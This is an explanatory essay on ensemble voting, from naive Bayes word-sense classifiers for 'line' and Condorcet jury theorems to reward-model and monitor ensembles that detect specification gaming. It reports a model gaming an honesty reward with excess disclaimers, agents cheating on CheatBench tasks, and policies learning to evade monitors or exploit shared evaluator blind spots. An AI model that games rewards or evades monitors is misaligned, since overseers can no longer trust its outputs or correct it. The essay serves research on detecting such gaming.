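# Voting among weak signals, from word-sense classifiers to reward-model ensembles that detect specification gaming

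## Choosing a word's meaning and spotting a gamed answer

An ensemble is a group of models (its members) whose outputs a program combines into one decision or score. The simplest way to combine them is by voting. In the 1990s and 2000s, computational linguists used ensembles to work out which meaning an ambiguous word has in a given sentence. They had many weak signals, classifiers that beat chance but are often wrong, and a vote among several could be more accurate than the best one. AI developers have since applied the idea to language models, which they train to give answers that score well on an automatic measure. Some answers score well without doing what anyone wanted. The checks that might catch these answers are also weak signals, and developers hope that several together will catch more than any one alone.

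### The six senses of "line"

Word sense disambiguation means deciding which meaning of an ambiguous word fits a given sentence. A program picks from a fixed list of senses, usually a dictionary's. The choice matters in translation. *The Interaction of Knowledge Sources in Word Sense Disambiguation* (Stevenson and Wilks, 2001) gives the example of English "bank", which becomes *banque* in French when it means a financial institution and *bord* when it means the edge of a river.

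The noun "line" is a standard test case. Pedersen, in *A Simple Approach to Building Ensembles of Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, describes a collection in which annotators marked 4,148 occurrences of the word with one of six senses:

| Sense of "line" | Illustration | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| product | a new line of shoes | 2,218 |
| telephone connection | the line went dead | 429 |
| written or spoken text | the actor forgot a line | 405 |
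| artificial division, boundary | the county line | 376 |
| thin, flexible object, cord | a fishing line | 371 |
| formation of people or things, queue | waiting in line | 349 |

A program that always answered "product" would be right 53% of the time on this collection. To do better, a program needs clues from the context.

Nearby words are the easiest clue to collect. Each of Pedersen's classifiers records only whether particular words occur within a set distance to the left or right of "line". It learns from the marked sentences how often each neighbour appears with each sense, so "dial" would favour the telephone sense and "fishing" the cord. Sometimes a single neighbour is enough to identify the sense. Agirre and Martinez point out in *Knowledge Sources for Word Sense Disambiguation* that the noun "match" has nine senses but only one is possible in "football match". More often the neighbours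 are common words that fit several senses.

Dictionary definitions supply a different kind of evidence. Pal and Saha (2015), in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, describe a method that Michael Lesk proposed in 1986. The program compares the definition of each sense of the ambiguous word with the definitions of the other words in the phrase, and chooses the sense whose definition shares the most words with them. Senses with long definitions are chosen too often because they have more words to share. Stevenson and Wilks reduced this bias by giving each shared word less weight the longer the definition it came from.

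Some dictionaries also give a sense a subject code, which labels the topic of texts where that sense is likely to occur. Wilks and Stevenson, in *Word Sense Disambiguation using Optimised Combinations of Knowledge Sources*, cite a code for accounting, a subdivision of economics. If many words in the surrounding paragraph have economic codes, a word's economic sense becomes more likely. But 56% of the senses in the dictionary they used have no main subject code.

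Finally, part of speech can rule out senses. In "My bank is on the corner", an example from *Sense Tagging*, "bank" is a noun, so it cannot refer to an aircraft turning, but it could still mean the side of a river or a financial institution. Part of speech does not help distinguish the six senses of "line" in the table, because all six are nouns.

Each clue fails on some words, but there is reason to think that different clues fail on different words, and the case for voting depends on this. In a majority vote, as Pal and Saha define it, each classifier votes for one sense, the sense with the most votes wins, and a random choice breaks ties. If the classifiers make mistakes on different sentences, the others will usually outvote a mistaken one.

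Stevenson and Wilks claimed more independence between their sources of evidence than their results show. They tested three sources separately on about 36,800 ambiguous words. Rules about which kinds of thing a verb or adjective can go with (only an animal can sleep, so "the bat slept" is not about sports equipment) found the right sense 45% of the time, overlapping definitions 65% and subject codes 79%. A program that combined them reached 90%, and they concluded that the three "must be orthogonal information sources". But a gain over the best single source shows only that the sources do not all fail on the same words, not that their errors are unrelated. The combining program also had evidence that none of the three sources used, including up to ten neighbouring words for each occurrence, and it learned from labelled examples how to weigh everything. In an earlier system, Wilks and Stevenson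 had also tried a plain vote, which scored 59%, little better than the sources one at a time, against 70% for a learned combination. They left the question of whether the sources were independent to later work.

These older word-sense classifiers are now obsolete as technology. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, find that the leading language models pick the right sense from a supplied list about 95% of the time. The older experiments remain useful because they come with an answer key, so anyone can count each classifier's mistakes and check how far they overlap. Even that key has errors, and Philippov and colleagues changed 211 labels in one widely used test set and removed 56 items.

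### How a score invites gaming

Open-ended questions have no such key. People can judge a few thousand answers, but training a language model takes far more judgements than that, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The language model whose answers it scores is called the policy.

To produce the training data, annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula σ(r(A) − r(B)) to predict the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B, where σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only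 the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the predictions.

Developers use the reward model's score in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n candidate answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy near its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues write the goal as the expected reward minus λ times a measure of how far the policy's answers have drifted from the original model's. A small λ lets the policy drift a long way to increase its reward.

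Either way, the top-scoring answers include both good ones and ones that the reward model overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and the proxy score that stands in for it. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards answers of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data, where the proxy is least reliable. Overoptimisation means pushing the proxy so far that true quality levels off or falls.

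Many such failures come from specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who gets the homework right by copying from a classmate and learns nothing. When the stated measure is a reward, this is usually called reward hacking. Gaming refers to particular behaviour, whereas overoptimisation is a trend across many answers, so a policy can game some prompts while its average quality is still rising.

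Many cases of specification gaming involve language models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on one of its models because the model had learned to collect the part of its reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Gaming also occurs in finished systems. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents hard assignments with a chance to cheat. In one, the agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while a file on the same computer held the coordinates. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the agents' cheating scores ranged from 11% to 78%. Phan and colleagues planted most of these opportunities deliberately, so the scores do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. They also warn that a low score shows only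 that an agent passed up the opportunities it was given.

### Three jobs for an ensemble

Developers may use an ensemble on this problem for any of three purposes, and the same ensemble can look good for one and be useless for another.

One use of a reward-model ensemble is to provide a better score to optimise. Several reward models score each answer, and their combined score replaces that of a single reward model in best-of-n selection or in training. Eisenstein and colleagues try the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers an answer's score when the members disagree about it. Because the members are trained on differences between scores, two of them may place their zero points differently for the same prompt, which would make a median meaningless. They therefore add a term to the training that pulls the scores towards zero.

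An ensemble's success at choosing an answer depends on the one it scores highest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes this success by how far the combined score overstates the chosen answer's quality and how much worse that answer is than the best candidate. Overrating every answer to a prompt by the same amount doesn't affect the choice, because the ranking stays the same. But an ensemble that is accurate on nearly all answers can still choose badly if the few it overrates often score highest.

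An ensemble can also flag outputs whose scores are unreliable. The signal is disagreement, the spread of the members' scores or votes on one item, and using it doesn't require knowing which member is right. Items with a wide spread can go to a human reviewer. Flagging works if the scores on those items are wrong more often than the scores on an equal number of items drawn at random. An honest answer on an obscure subject may produce as wide a spread as a gamed one, so a wide spread does not necessarily indicate gaming.

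A monitor is any detector that flags suspected gaming. It may be a language-model judge, prompted to grade an answer or look for cheating in it, or a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it produces an answer) instead of the text. Each member of an ensemble of monitors estimates whether the policy cheated, not how good its answer is. CheatBench uses such detectors to label its results. Depending on the task, either a language model assesses the full record of what the agent did or a classifier works from the logged events.

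Judging a detector requires both the share of gamed outputs it catches and the share of honest ones it wrongly flags. Suppose ten answers in a thousand are gamed, and a monitor catches 90% of those while flagging 5% of the honest answers. It will produce nine correct flags and about fifty false alarms. False alarms waste reviewers' time and lead people to distrust the monitor. Anthropic reports that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

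The jobs also overlap in practice. If a developer subtracts a monitor's output from the reward, the monitor becomes part of the score, and training will favour whatever escapes it. When Anthropic adapted a classifier for use during reinforcement learning, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Treating disagreement among ensemble members as a sign of gaming also mixes the jobs. This works only when the members differ about the gamed answer, and Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded, useless reply that every member of one ensemble rated highly.

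Word-sense classifiers had two advantages over reward models. Their designers could give them different evidence, such as neighbouring words for one and dictionary definitions for another. The sentences they judged also came from sources like the *Wall Street Journal* and were not written to mislead a classifier. Reward models often share their training data and underlying language model, and the answers they judge come from a process that favours high scores. Wang and colleagues argue that policies and their evaluators often settle on shared blind spots as they adapt to each other over repeated rounds. Voting among word-sense classifiers is justified because they make different mistakes. Does it still help when the voters are reward models that were trained alike and the answers were chosen for scoring well?

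## Why independent votes add up and what correlation takes away

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 how much a jury gains from voting when its members' mistakes are unrelated. His result is the natural starting point for judging reward models trained alike, because we can change one of his assumptions at a time and calculate how much accuracy the vote loses.

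### Condorcet's jury theorem

Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list the assumptions of the Condorcet jury theorem. Exactly one of two options is right, and each is equally likely to be right before the vote. Voters choose independently, each with the same probability p of choosing correctly, and the majority wins. If p is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If p is below one half, accuracy falls towards zero as the jury grows. If p is exactly one half, adding voters makes no difference.

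For an odd number of voters m, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(m, h) pʰ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʰ, summed over h from (m + 1)/2 to m.

Here h is the number of voters who are right, and C(m, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of m. If three voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With five such voters the majority is right 84% of the time, and with nine, 90%. Weaker voters gain much less. When nine voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right only 62% of the time.

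Adding two voters to the jury of three changes the result only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. The right answer is one vote behind 18.9% of the time, and both newcomers are right 49% of the time, so they correct a wrong result in 9.3% of all cases. The right answer is one vote ahead 44.1% of the time, and both newcomers are wrong 9% of the time, so they overturn a right result in 4.0% of all cases. Accuracy therefore rises from 78% to 84%. For a jury of any size, the ratio of corrected results to overturned right ones is p to 1 − p, so extra voters help when p is above one half and hurt when it is below.

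The theorem requires votes to be conditionally independent, which means that for someone who already knows the right answer, learning that one voter got it wrong gives no hint about the others. Good voters still tend to agree, because each is likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) pairs this condition with a stricter demand on competence. Each voter must be right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent, not just on average over the two cases.

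The stricter demand matters for monitors because gamed answers may be rare. Suppose three independent monitors each catch 40% of gamed answers and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. If one answer in a hundred is gamed, each monitor is right 94% of the time. But a majority vote of the three catches 35% of gamed answers, and a majority vote of nine such monitors catches 27%. The three-monitor vote does reduce false alarms, from 5% to 0.7%. A developer who cares more about missed gaming could act on a single flag from any of the three instead, which would catch 78% of gamed answers and raise false alarms to 14%.

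Choosing among the six senses of "line" requires a version of the theorem that covers more than two options. Pivato (2017) notes in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that later authors developed one, in which the most popular option wins.

### Weighing unequal voters

Condorcet's voters are all equally good. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five independent voters, of whom two are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is slightly worse than letting one of the good voters decide alone. The best rule lets the two good voters decide when they agree and has the other three break the tie when they don't, which is right 92.7% of the time.

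That rule is a weighted vote, and the weights come from Bayes' theorem. Call the two options A and B, let them be equally likely at the start, and let voter i be right with probability pᵢ. If A is the right answer, the probability of the votes actually cast is a product with a factor pᵢ for everyone who chose A and a factor 1 − pᵢ for everyone who chose B. If B is right, the factors swap. Divide the first product by the second and the result is the odds in favour of A. Each vote for A has multiplied those odds by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and each vote for B has divided them by the same quantity. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so voter i should get the weight

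wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

and the group should choose the side with the larger total. No other rule can be right more often, since this one picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes.

In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) had in mind groups such as a firm's department heads, who share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it. Shapley separately found the same voting weights, and he and Grofman then learned that engineers working on pattern recognition already had them.

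With natural logarithms, a 90% voter has weight log 9 = 2.20 and a 60% voter has weight log 1.5 = 0.41. Three 60% voters have a combined weight of 1.22, so if all three disagree with the 90% voter, the group should still follow the 90% voter, and it will be right in 73% of such cases. Six 60% voters must agree to outweigh one 90% voter. A voter at 50% gets no weight, and a voter who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

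If a voter's error rate depends on which answer is right, its votes for the two options need different weights. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* gives the general form of the weight as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the vote is under one answer than under the other. The previous section's monitor catches 90% of gamed answers and flags 5% of honest ones, so its flag is 18 times as probable for a gamed answer as for an honest one. If one answer in a hundred is gamed, a flag multiplies the odds of gaming by 18 and raises the probability to 15%. A flag from a second, independent monitor of the same quality multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability to 77%. If the second monitor always repeats the first, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 15%, but a program that assumed independence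 would still report 77%.

### Naive Bayes as a vote among clues

Pedersen's word-sense classifiers, which look for particular words near "line", make this kind of calculation internally. They are naive Bayes classifiers. Write S for the sense and F₁, F₂, … for the clues. Pedersen gives the model as

p(F₁, F₂, …, S) = p(S) × p(F₁|S) × p(F₂|S) × …

The probabilities come from counts in the labelled sentences, and the program chooses the sense with the largest product.

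Dividing one sense's product by the other's and taking logarithms gives a sum that compares the two senses. One term is the log of how many times more common the first sense is overall, and each clue adds the log of how many times more probable it is under the first sense than under the second. Each clue therefore counts as a weighted vote, with the same kind of weight as a juror's, and the overall frequency of the senses counts as one more. If "dial" appears in 10% of the sentences about telephone lines and 0.1% of those about cords, its presence adds log 100 = 4.6 in favour of the telephone sense, more than the combined weight of two agreeing jurors who are each right 90% of the time. If "dial" never appeared with the cord sense in the training sentences, its estimated probability under that sense would be zero, and its presence would rule out the cord sense regardless of the other clues.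 Pedersen avoids this by replacing zeros with a very small probability.

"Naive" refers to the assumption that clues are conditionally independent given the sense, which isn't true in real sentences. "Fishing" and "rod" often come together, so when a sentence contains both, the classifier counts nearly the same evidence twice and becomes more confident than it should be. It only has to rank the right sense first, though, and inflated confidence often leaves the ranking unchanged.

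Each naive Bayes classifier treats its clues as independent, and a vote among several of them also treats the classifiers as independent. Pedersen's classifiers differ in how many words they read on either side of "line", so a word right next to it can influence nearly all of them. If that word is misleading, they may all go wrong together.

### What correlation costs

Voters who never communicate can still share mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that make votes correlated even in a secret ballot: the same evidence, concepts and methods, and the same distracting noise or heat in the room. Classifiers trained on the same examples have a similar common cause.

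The cost is easiest to calculate for an average of scores. Let each of m members score an answer with an error of variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here that means m variances, each σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρσ². An average divides the sum by m, which divides its variance by m², so the variance of the average error is

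σ²(1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m).

This is σ²/m when ρ = 0, the familiar benefit of averaging, and σ² when ρ = 1, where the ensemble is no better than one member. The same expression can be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m. The second term shrinks as members join, but the first comes from the error that all members share and sets a floor that averaging cannot lower. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that this floor is classical in portfolio theory, where it limits what investors gain from holding many assets that fall together.

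How many independent members would give the same variance? Setting the expression equal to σ²/k and solving for k gives the effective number of votes,

k = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

As m grows, k approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Error correlation ρ | 3 members | 9 members | 25 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 25.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5 |
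| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.4, going from nine members to 25 takes almost three times as much computation and adds about a fifth of an independent vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result for language-model judges.

The effective number compares variances, so it does not directly measure how often a majority is right. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time. On a random 40% of questions, all voters copy a single draw, so they are all right or all wrong. On the other 60%, they vote independently. The correlation between any two voters' errors is then exactly 0.4. A majority of nine voters is right with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.82, against 0.90 if they were fully independent. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% on the independent questions but stays at 70% on the copied ones,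 so overall accuracy cannot exceed 0.28 + 0.60 = 0.88. By variance, even an unlimited number of these voters is equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones, yet 88% is slightly higher than the accuracy of seven independent voters.

Copying also changes how reliable a lopsided vote is. If nine independent 70% voters all agree, the odds that they are right are about 2,000 to 1. In the copying model, a unanimous vote is right only 72% of the time, because most unanimous votes come from copying. An eight-to-one vote is right 99.7% of the time, because the vote can only split when the voters are not copying. Real ensembles will not match this model exactly, but it shows that unanimity among similar models can be weak evidence.

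In a courtroom, the evidence might be the single draw. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence requires the defendant's guilt or innocence to be the latest common cause of all the votes. Usually the evidence is a later common cause, because all the jurors see the same witnesses and exhibits. As Pivato summarises their result, even a very large group that relies on a few unreliable sources can be no more reliable than those sources.

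The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for the theorem, which assumes both that jurors err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Among cases with the same evidence, the jurors' errors may well be independent, because their common causes are held fixed. But some bodies of evidence are misleading, and in those cases each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. The assumption of competence is therefore plausible only across cases with different evidence, where the common causes vary and independence is no longer plausible.

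Suppose voters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which are traps. Their overall accuracy is again 70%, and they vote independently within each kind of question. A majority vote of nine is right on 98% of the ordinary questions but only 10% of the traps, where a single voter is right 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 80%, and larger juries do no better. An answer that exploits a weakness common to several reward models is a trap in this sense. This example fixes traps at a fifth of all questions, but selecting answers for high scores could make them more common.

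### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Log-odds weights require each voter's accuracy, but open-ended answers may have no answer key to measure it against. Agreement among the voters can be enough to estimate the weights. By a theorem that Grofman and colleagues call "correcting a true-false exam without an answer key," more accurate voters agree with the majority more often, provided the voters are independent and usually right. For accuracies between about 55% and 76%, a voter's ideal weight is roughly proportional to how far its agreement rate exceeds one half. Shapley and Grofman mention unpublished work by Nicholas Miller, who scored the most popular answers to a real multiple-choice exam as if one person had given them. The score was well above the exam-takers' average.

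With three independent voters, we can calculate each one's accuracy exactly from how often each pair agrees. Let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, where pᵢ is voter i's accuracy, so that a coin-tosser has a = 0 and a perfect voter has a = 1. Two independent voters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so twice their agreement rate, minus one, equals the product of their a values. Suppose voters 1 and 2 agree on 66% of questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. The three products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and voter 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 70% for voter 2 and 60% for voter 3. We also have to assume that the voters are mostly right, because three voters who were right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree just as often.

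The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method in 1979 that copes with several options, many voters and different error rates for each answer. It goes round a loop:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer to each question.
2. Compare each voter with the provisional answers and estimate how often it gives each response when each answer is right.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of every possible answer to every question, much as naive Bayes does with clues.
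4. Go back to the second step with these probabilities in place of the provisional answers, and stop when the figures settle.

This procedure is an example of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some quantity, here the right answer, is never observed. The procedure gives more weight to voters that often pick well-supported answers, then uses the new weights to reassess which answers are well supported.

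The method depends on conditional independence because it attributes agreement between voters to accuracy alone. In the three-voter example, suppose voters 2 and 3 share some mistakes, so that they agree on 70% of questions instead of 54%. Nobody's accuracy has changed, and voter 1 still agrees with each of them as often as before. But the same algebra now estimates accuracies of 68% for voter 1, 95% for voter 2 and 72% for voter 3, so the best voter appears to be the worst. Weights based on these estimates let voter 2 overrule the other two, and the group is right 70% of the time, compared with 90% if it had followed voter 1. Dawid and Skene's loop has the same problem, and more questions do not help, because the agreement rates in this example are already exact.

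An anchor, which is outside evidence of the right answers such as an exact test or a careful human check, would expose the mistake. Checking a hundred of voter 1's answers would show that about ninety are right, too many for the estimate of 68% to be plausible. Without an anchor, a cluster of accurate voters and a cluster of voters that share the same errors can have identical patterns of agreement.

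### Theorems about correlated juries

From the 1980s onwards, mathematicians asked how dependent voters could be before Condorcet's conclusion failed. Krishna Ladha gave a widely used answer in 1992. As Pivato reports it, a growing jury still approaches certainty if the average covariance between its voters is small enough. Pivato's own theorem extends this to many other voting rules and requires the average covariance to shrink towards zero as voters join. Shrinking matters because, in the variance formula, the floor on the variance doesn't fall if ρ stays at 0.4 however many voters there are. It falls only if new voters' mistakes are less correlated with everyone else's.

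Ladha and Sven Berg also studied contagion, where one vote makes the next more likely to match it. A standard model uses an urn that starts with seven balls marked "right" and three marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, then returns it along with another of the same kind. Each voter, considered alone, is right 70% of the time, but an early mistake makes later ones more likely. The majority's accuracy therefore rises as the jury grows, but levels off at about 91%.

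*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) examines a different source of dependence, an opinion leader. It treats juries and machines with redundant components as the same mathematical problem. In the simplest leader model, each voter follows the leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 70% of the time when deciding alone. If a quarter of the voters follow a mistaken leader, correct votes from the rest still make up 0.75 × 0.7 = 52.5% of the total, and a large enough jury gets the answer right. If 30% follow, the figure is 49%, so a huge jury is wrong whenever the leader is and is only as accurate as one person. Grofman and colleagues give a similar case in which voters are right 60% of the time and a 20% chance of following the leader removes the benefit of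 numbers.

The correlation between two ordinary voters is only 0.09 in the 30% case and 0.4 in the copying model, yet the copying jury does much better. A designer cannot work out how often the whole group will fail from the average pairwise correlation alone, as Chen proves for language models.

Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, show that a growing jury is certain to reach the right verdict in the limit if the covariances add up to zero or less and average accuracy does not fall towards one half too quickly. It cannot reach certainty if average accuracy is less than one half plus the variance that remains in the share of right votes as the jury grows. Many juries meet neither condition. The second condition does not rule out certainty for the copying model, whose accuracy of 0.70 exceeds 0.584, but the model still stops at 88%. Peleg and Zamir also construct juries that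 become certain although the average covariance stays positive, by adding correlated voters to a majority who are always right.

Shapley and Grofman offer a more practical suggestion for voters who fall into blocs that are correlated inside but roughly independent of each other. They suggest finding the best rule within each bloc, then treating the bloc's decision as one vote with a log-odds weight. Suppose a developer has seven reward models, each right 70% of the time, and five of them are near-copies. In a plain majority vote, the five always outvote the other two, so accuracy stays at 70%. Counting the five as one vote alongside the other two raises it to 78%. But the blocs must reflect real correlation. Dividing nine independent 70% voters into three groups of three, then voting within each group and among the groups, lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%.

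Negatively correlated voters can be more accurate as a group than independent ones. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong on each question, nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. Any given voter is therefore right 60% of the time. A majority of three independent 60% voters would be right 65% of the time, but a majority of these three is right 81% of the time, because it is right whenever the other two voters are both right. Since one voter is always wrong, a unanimous vote is always wrong too, so a rule that follows two-to-one majorities and chooses the opposite of unanimous votes is right 82% of the time.

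A designer can make errors only so negatively correlated. The variance of an average cannot be negative, so the correlation among m members cannot be lower than −1/(m − 1), which is −0.5 for three members and −0.125 for nine. Negative correlation also doesn't guarantee improvement. For example, suppose exactly one of three interchangeable voters is right on 40% of questions, exactly two are right on another 40%, and all three are right on the remaining 20%. Each voter is right 60% of the time and their errors have a correlation of −0.11, but the majority is also right only 60% of the time, compared with 65% for an independent group. Negative correlation helps when it makes wrong majorities less common, but here two voters are wrong together too often.

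Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, challenged a different assumption. Their paper is about incentives, although Kohli cites it as showing that correlated voters can do worse than individuals. They found that voters who all want the right answer may still have reason not to vote for the option their own information favours. A vote matters only when the others are tied, and a tie is evidence. Suppose each of three jurors gets a private signal that points to guilt 95% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 40% of the time if the defendant is innocent. A juror with a guilty signal should think guilt more likely than not. But if the other two have split, one of them has seen an innocent signal, which is rare for a guilty defendant. The probability of guilt is then only 32%, so the juror should vote to acquit.

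Classifiers trained separately to be accurate do not reason about ties, so this problem does not arise for them in the same way. But the example shows that a simple majority was the wrong rule for those signals. With log-likelihood weights, one innocent signal outweighs two guilty ones, and a designer who knows the error rates can get the same result by requiring all three votes to convict.

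## Simple classifiers voting on the words "line" and "interest"

In an experiment published in 2000, Pedersen gave nine naive Bayes classifiers one vote each. Their combined vote beat the best single classifier on both words he tried, "line" and "interest", but by much less than the jury theorem predicts for nine independent voters.

### Choosing nine voters out of 81

The first word was "line", with the six senses listed earlier. More than half of the full collection has the "product" sense, so Pedersen, like earlier researchers, drew 349 sentences at random for each sense, 2,094 in all. A program that always gave the same answer would be right only 17% of the time on this sample. The second word was "interest", in 2,368 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and for this word he kept the natural proportions of the six senses. The sense "money paid for the use of money" accounts for 53%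 of the sentences, and the rarest sense has only 11 examples.

Each classifier read 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 25 or 50 words to the left of the ambiguous word and any of the same numbers to the right. Pedersen trained one classifier for each of the 81 pairings. He then sorted the window sizes into narrow (0 to 2 words), medium (3 to 5) and wide (10 to 50), and grouped the classifiers by their left and right ranges. This gave nine groups of nine, and the most accurate classifier in each group joined the ensemble.

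To test the vote, he shuffled each word's sentences and divided them into five equal parts. He trained the classifiers on four parts and split the fifth in half, using one half to choose the members and the other to score their vote. He repeated this five times, holding out a different part each time. The two halves have to be separate because a classifier that ranks first in its group partly by luck will seem more accurate than it is if it is scored on the same sentences used to choose it.

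The winners of the nine groups had these accuracies on the sentences used for choosing them:

| Words read to the left | Words read to the right | "line" | "interest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0–2 | 79% | 85% |
| 0–2 | 3–5 | 80% | 86% |
| 0–2 | 10–50 | 81% | 84% |
| 3–5 | 0–2 | 82% | 86% |
| 3–5 | 3–5 | 83% | 86% |
| 3–5 | 10–50 | 84% | 84% |
| 10–50 | 0–2 | 81% | 83% |
| 10–50 | 3–5 | 83% | 83% |
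| 10–50 | 10–50 | 84% | 82% |

The best single classifier for "line" used four words to the left and 25 to the right and was right 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the vote. For "interest", the best classifier used four words to the left and one to the right and was right 86% of the time, compared with 89% for the vote. Voting therefore removed a quarter of the best classifier's errors on "line" and about a fifth on "interest", and Pedersen found both gains statistically significant. However, his published scores for single classifiers come from the half used to choose classifiers, while the vote's scores come from the other half. This probably makes the gain look slightly too small, because the highest of 81 scores is likely to be partly luck.

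### How independent were the nine?

The nine members of Pedersen's ensemble averaged 82% on "line", and voting added six points. On a two-way choice, nine independent voters with that accuracy would reach about 99% by majority vote. Even three would reach 91%, which is better than his nine did. These figures understate the shortfall because "line" has six senses, and independent voters who are wrong would often pick different wrong senses, which makes them easier to outvote. Errors in the answer key may explain a little of the gap, since a correct vote counts as a mistake when the label is wrong.

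The classifiers could make the same mistakes because they used the same algorithm, overlapping windows and the same labelled sentences. A wrong label could therefore mislead all of them. More recent work suggests that wrong labels can be a serious problem. Philippov and colleagues used leading language models to relabel a standard training collection, then retrained three older word-sense systems without changing their design. Accuracy rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. A vote among systems trained on the old labels could not have corrected mistakes that all of them had learned.

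Pedersen's unsuccessful attempts are the best evidence that overlap was the problem. He first let all 81 classifiers vote, which gave an accuracy of about 81% on "interest" and just under 80% on "line", both worse than the best single classifier. The classifiers averaged 81% and 77% on their own, so voting added almost nothing on "interest" and less than three points on "line".

He also tried a vote among the nine classifiers for "interest" that had medium windows on both sides. They averaged 85% individually, and their vote scored 84%. The nine he finally chose from different ranges averaged 84%, but their vote scored 89%. Both ensembles had nine members of nearly equal accuracy, so the difference must come mainly from how often the members made the same mistakes. These were preliminary experiments, but a five-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

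Choosing by accuracy alone would have produced an ensemble much like the one that failed. The most accurate classifiers for "interest" all used windows of two to five words to the left and one to five to the right. By taking the best classifier from each range of window sizes, Pedersen included classifiers with wide windows, which were two to four points less accurate than the best overall but covered words the others missed. The rule relies on classifiers making different mistakes when their window sizes differ enough, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

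When Pedersen weighted each vote by the probability that the classifier had calculated, accuracy fell to 82% on "line" and 83% on "interest". He does not explain why. One likely reason is that the naive Bayes product has one factor per clue, so a wide window, which has many more clues, gives a far smaller number than a narrow one. The weights would then have depended more on the number of clues than on how reliable the classifier was.

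### Local and topical clues

Pedersen did not report how often the classifiers in his ensemble failed on the same sentences. Towell and Voorhees (1998) measured this for two neural networks in *Disambiguating Highly Ambiguous Words*, also using 349 sentences for each sense of "line". One network used local clues, the three words or punctuation marks on either side of "line" and their exact positions. The other used topical clues, informative words in the same sentence and usually the sentence before it, regardless of order.

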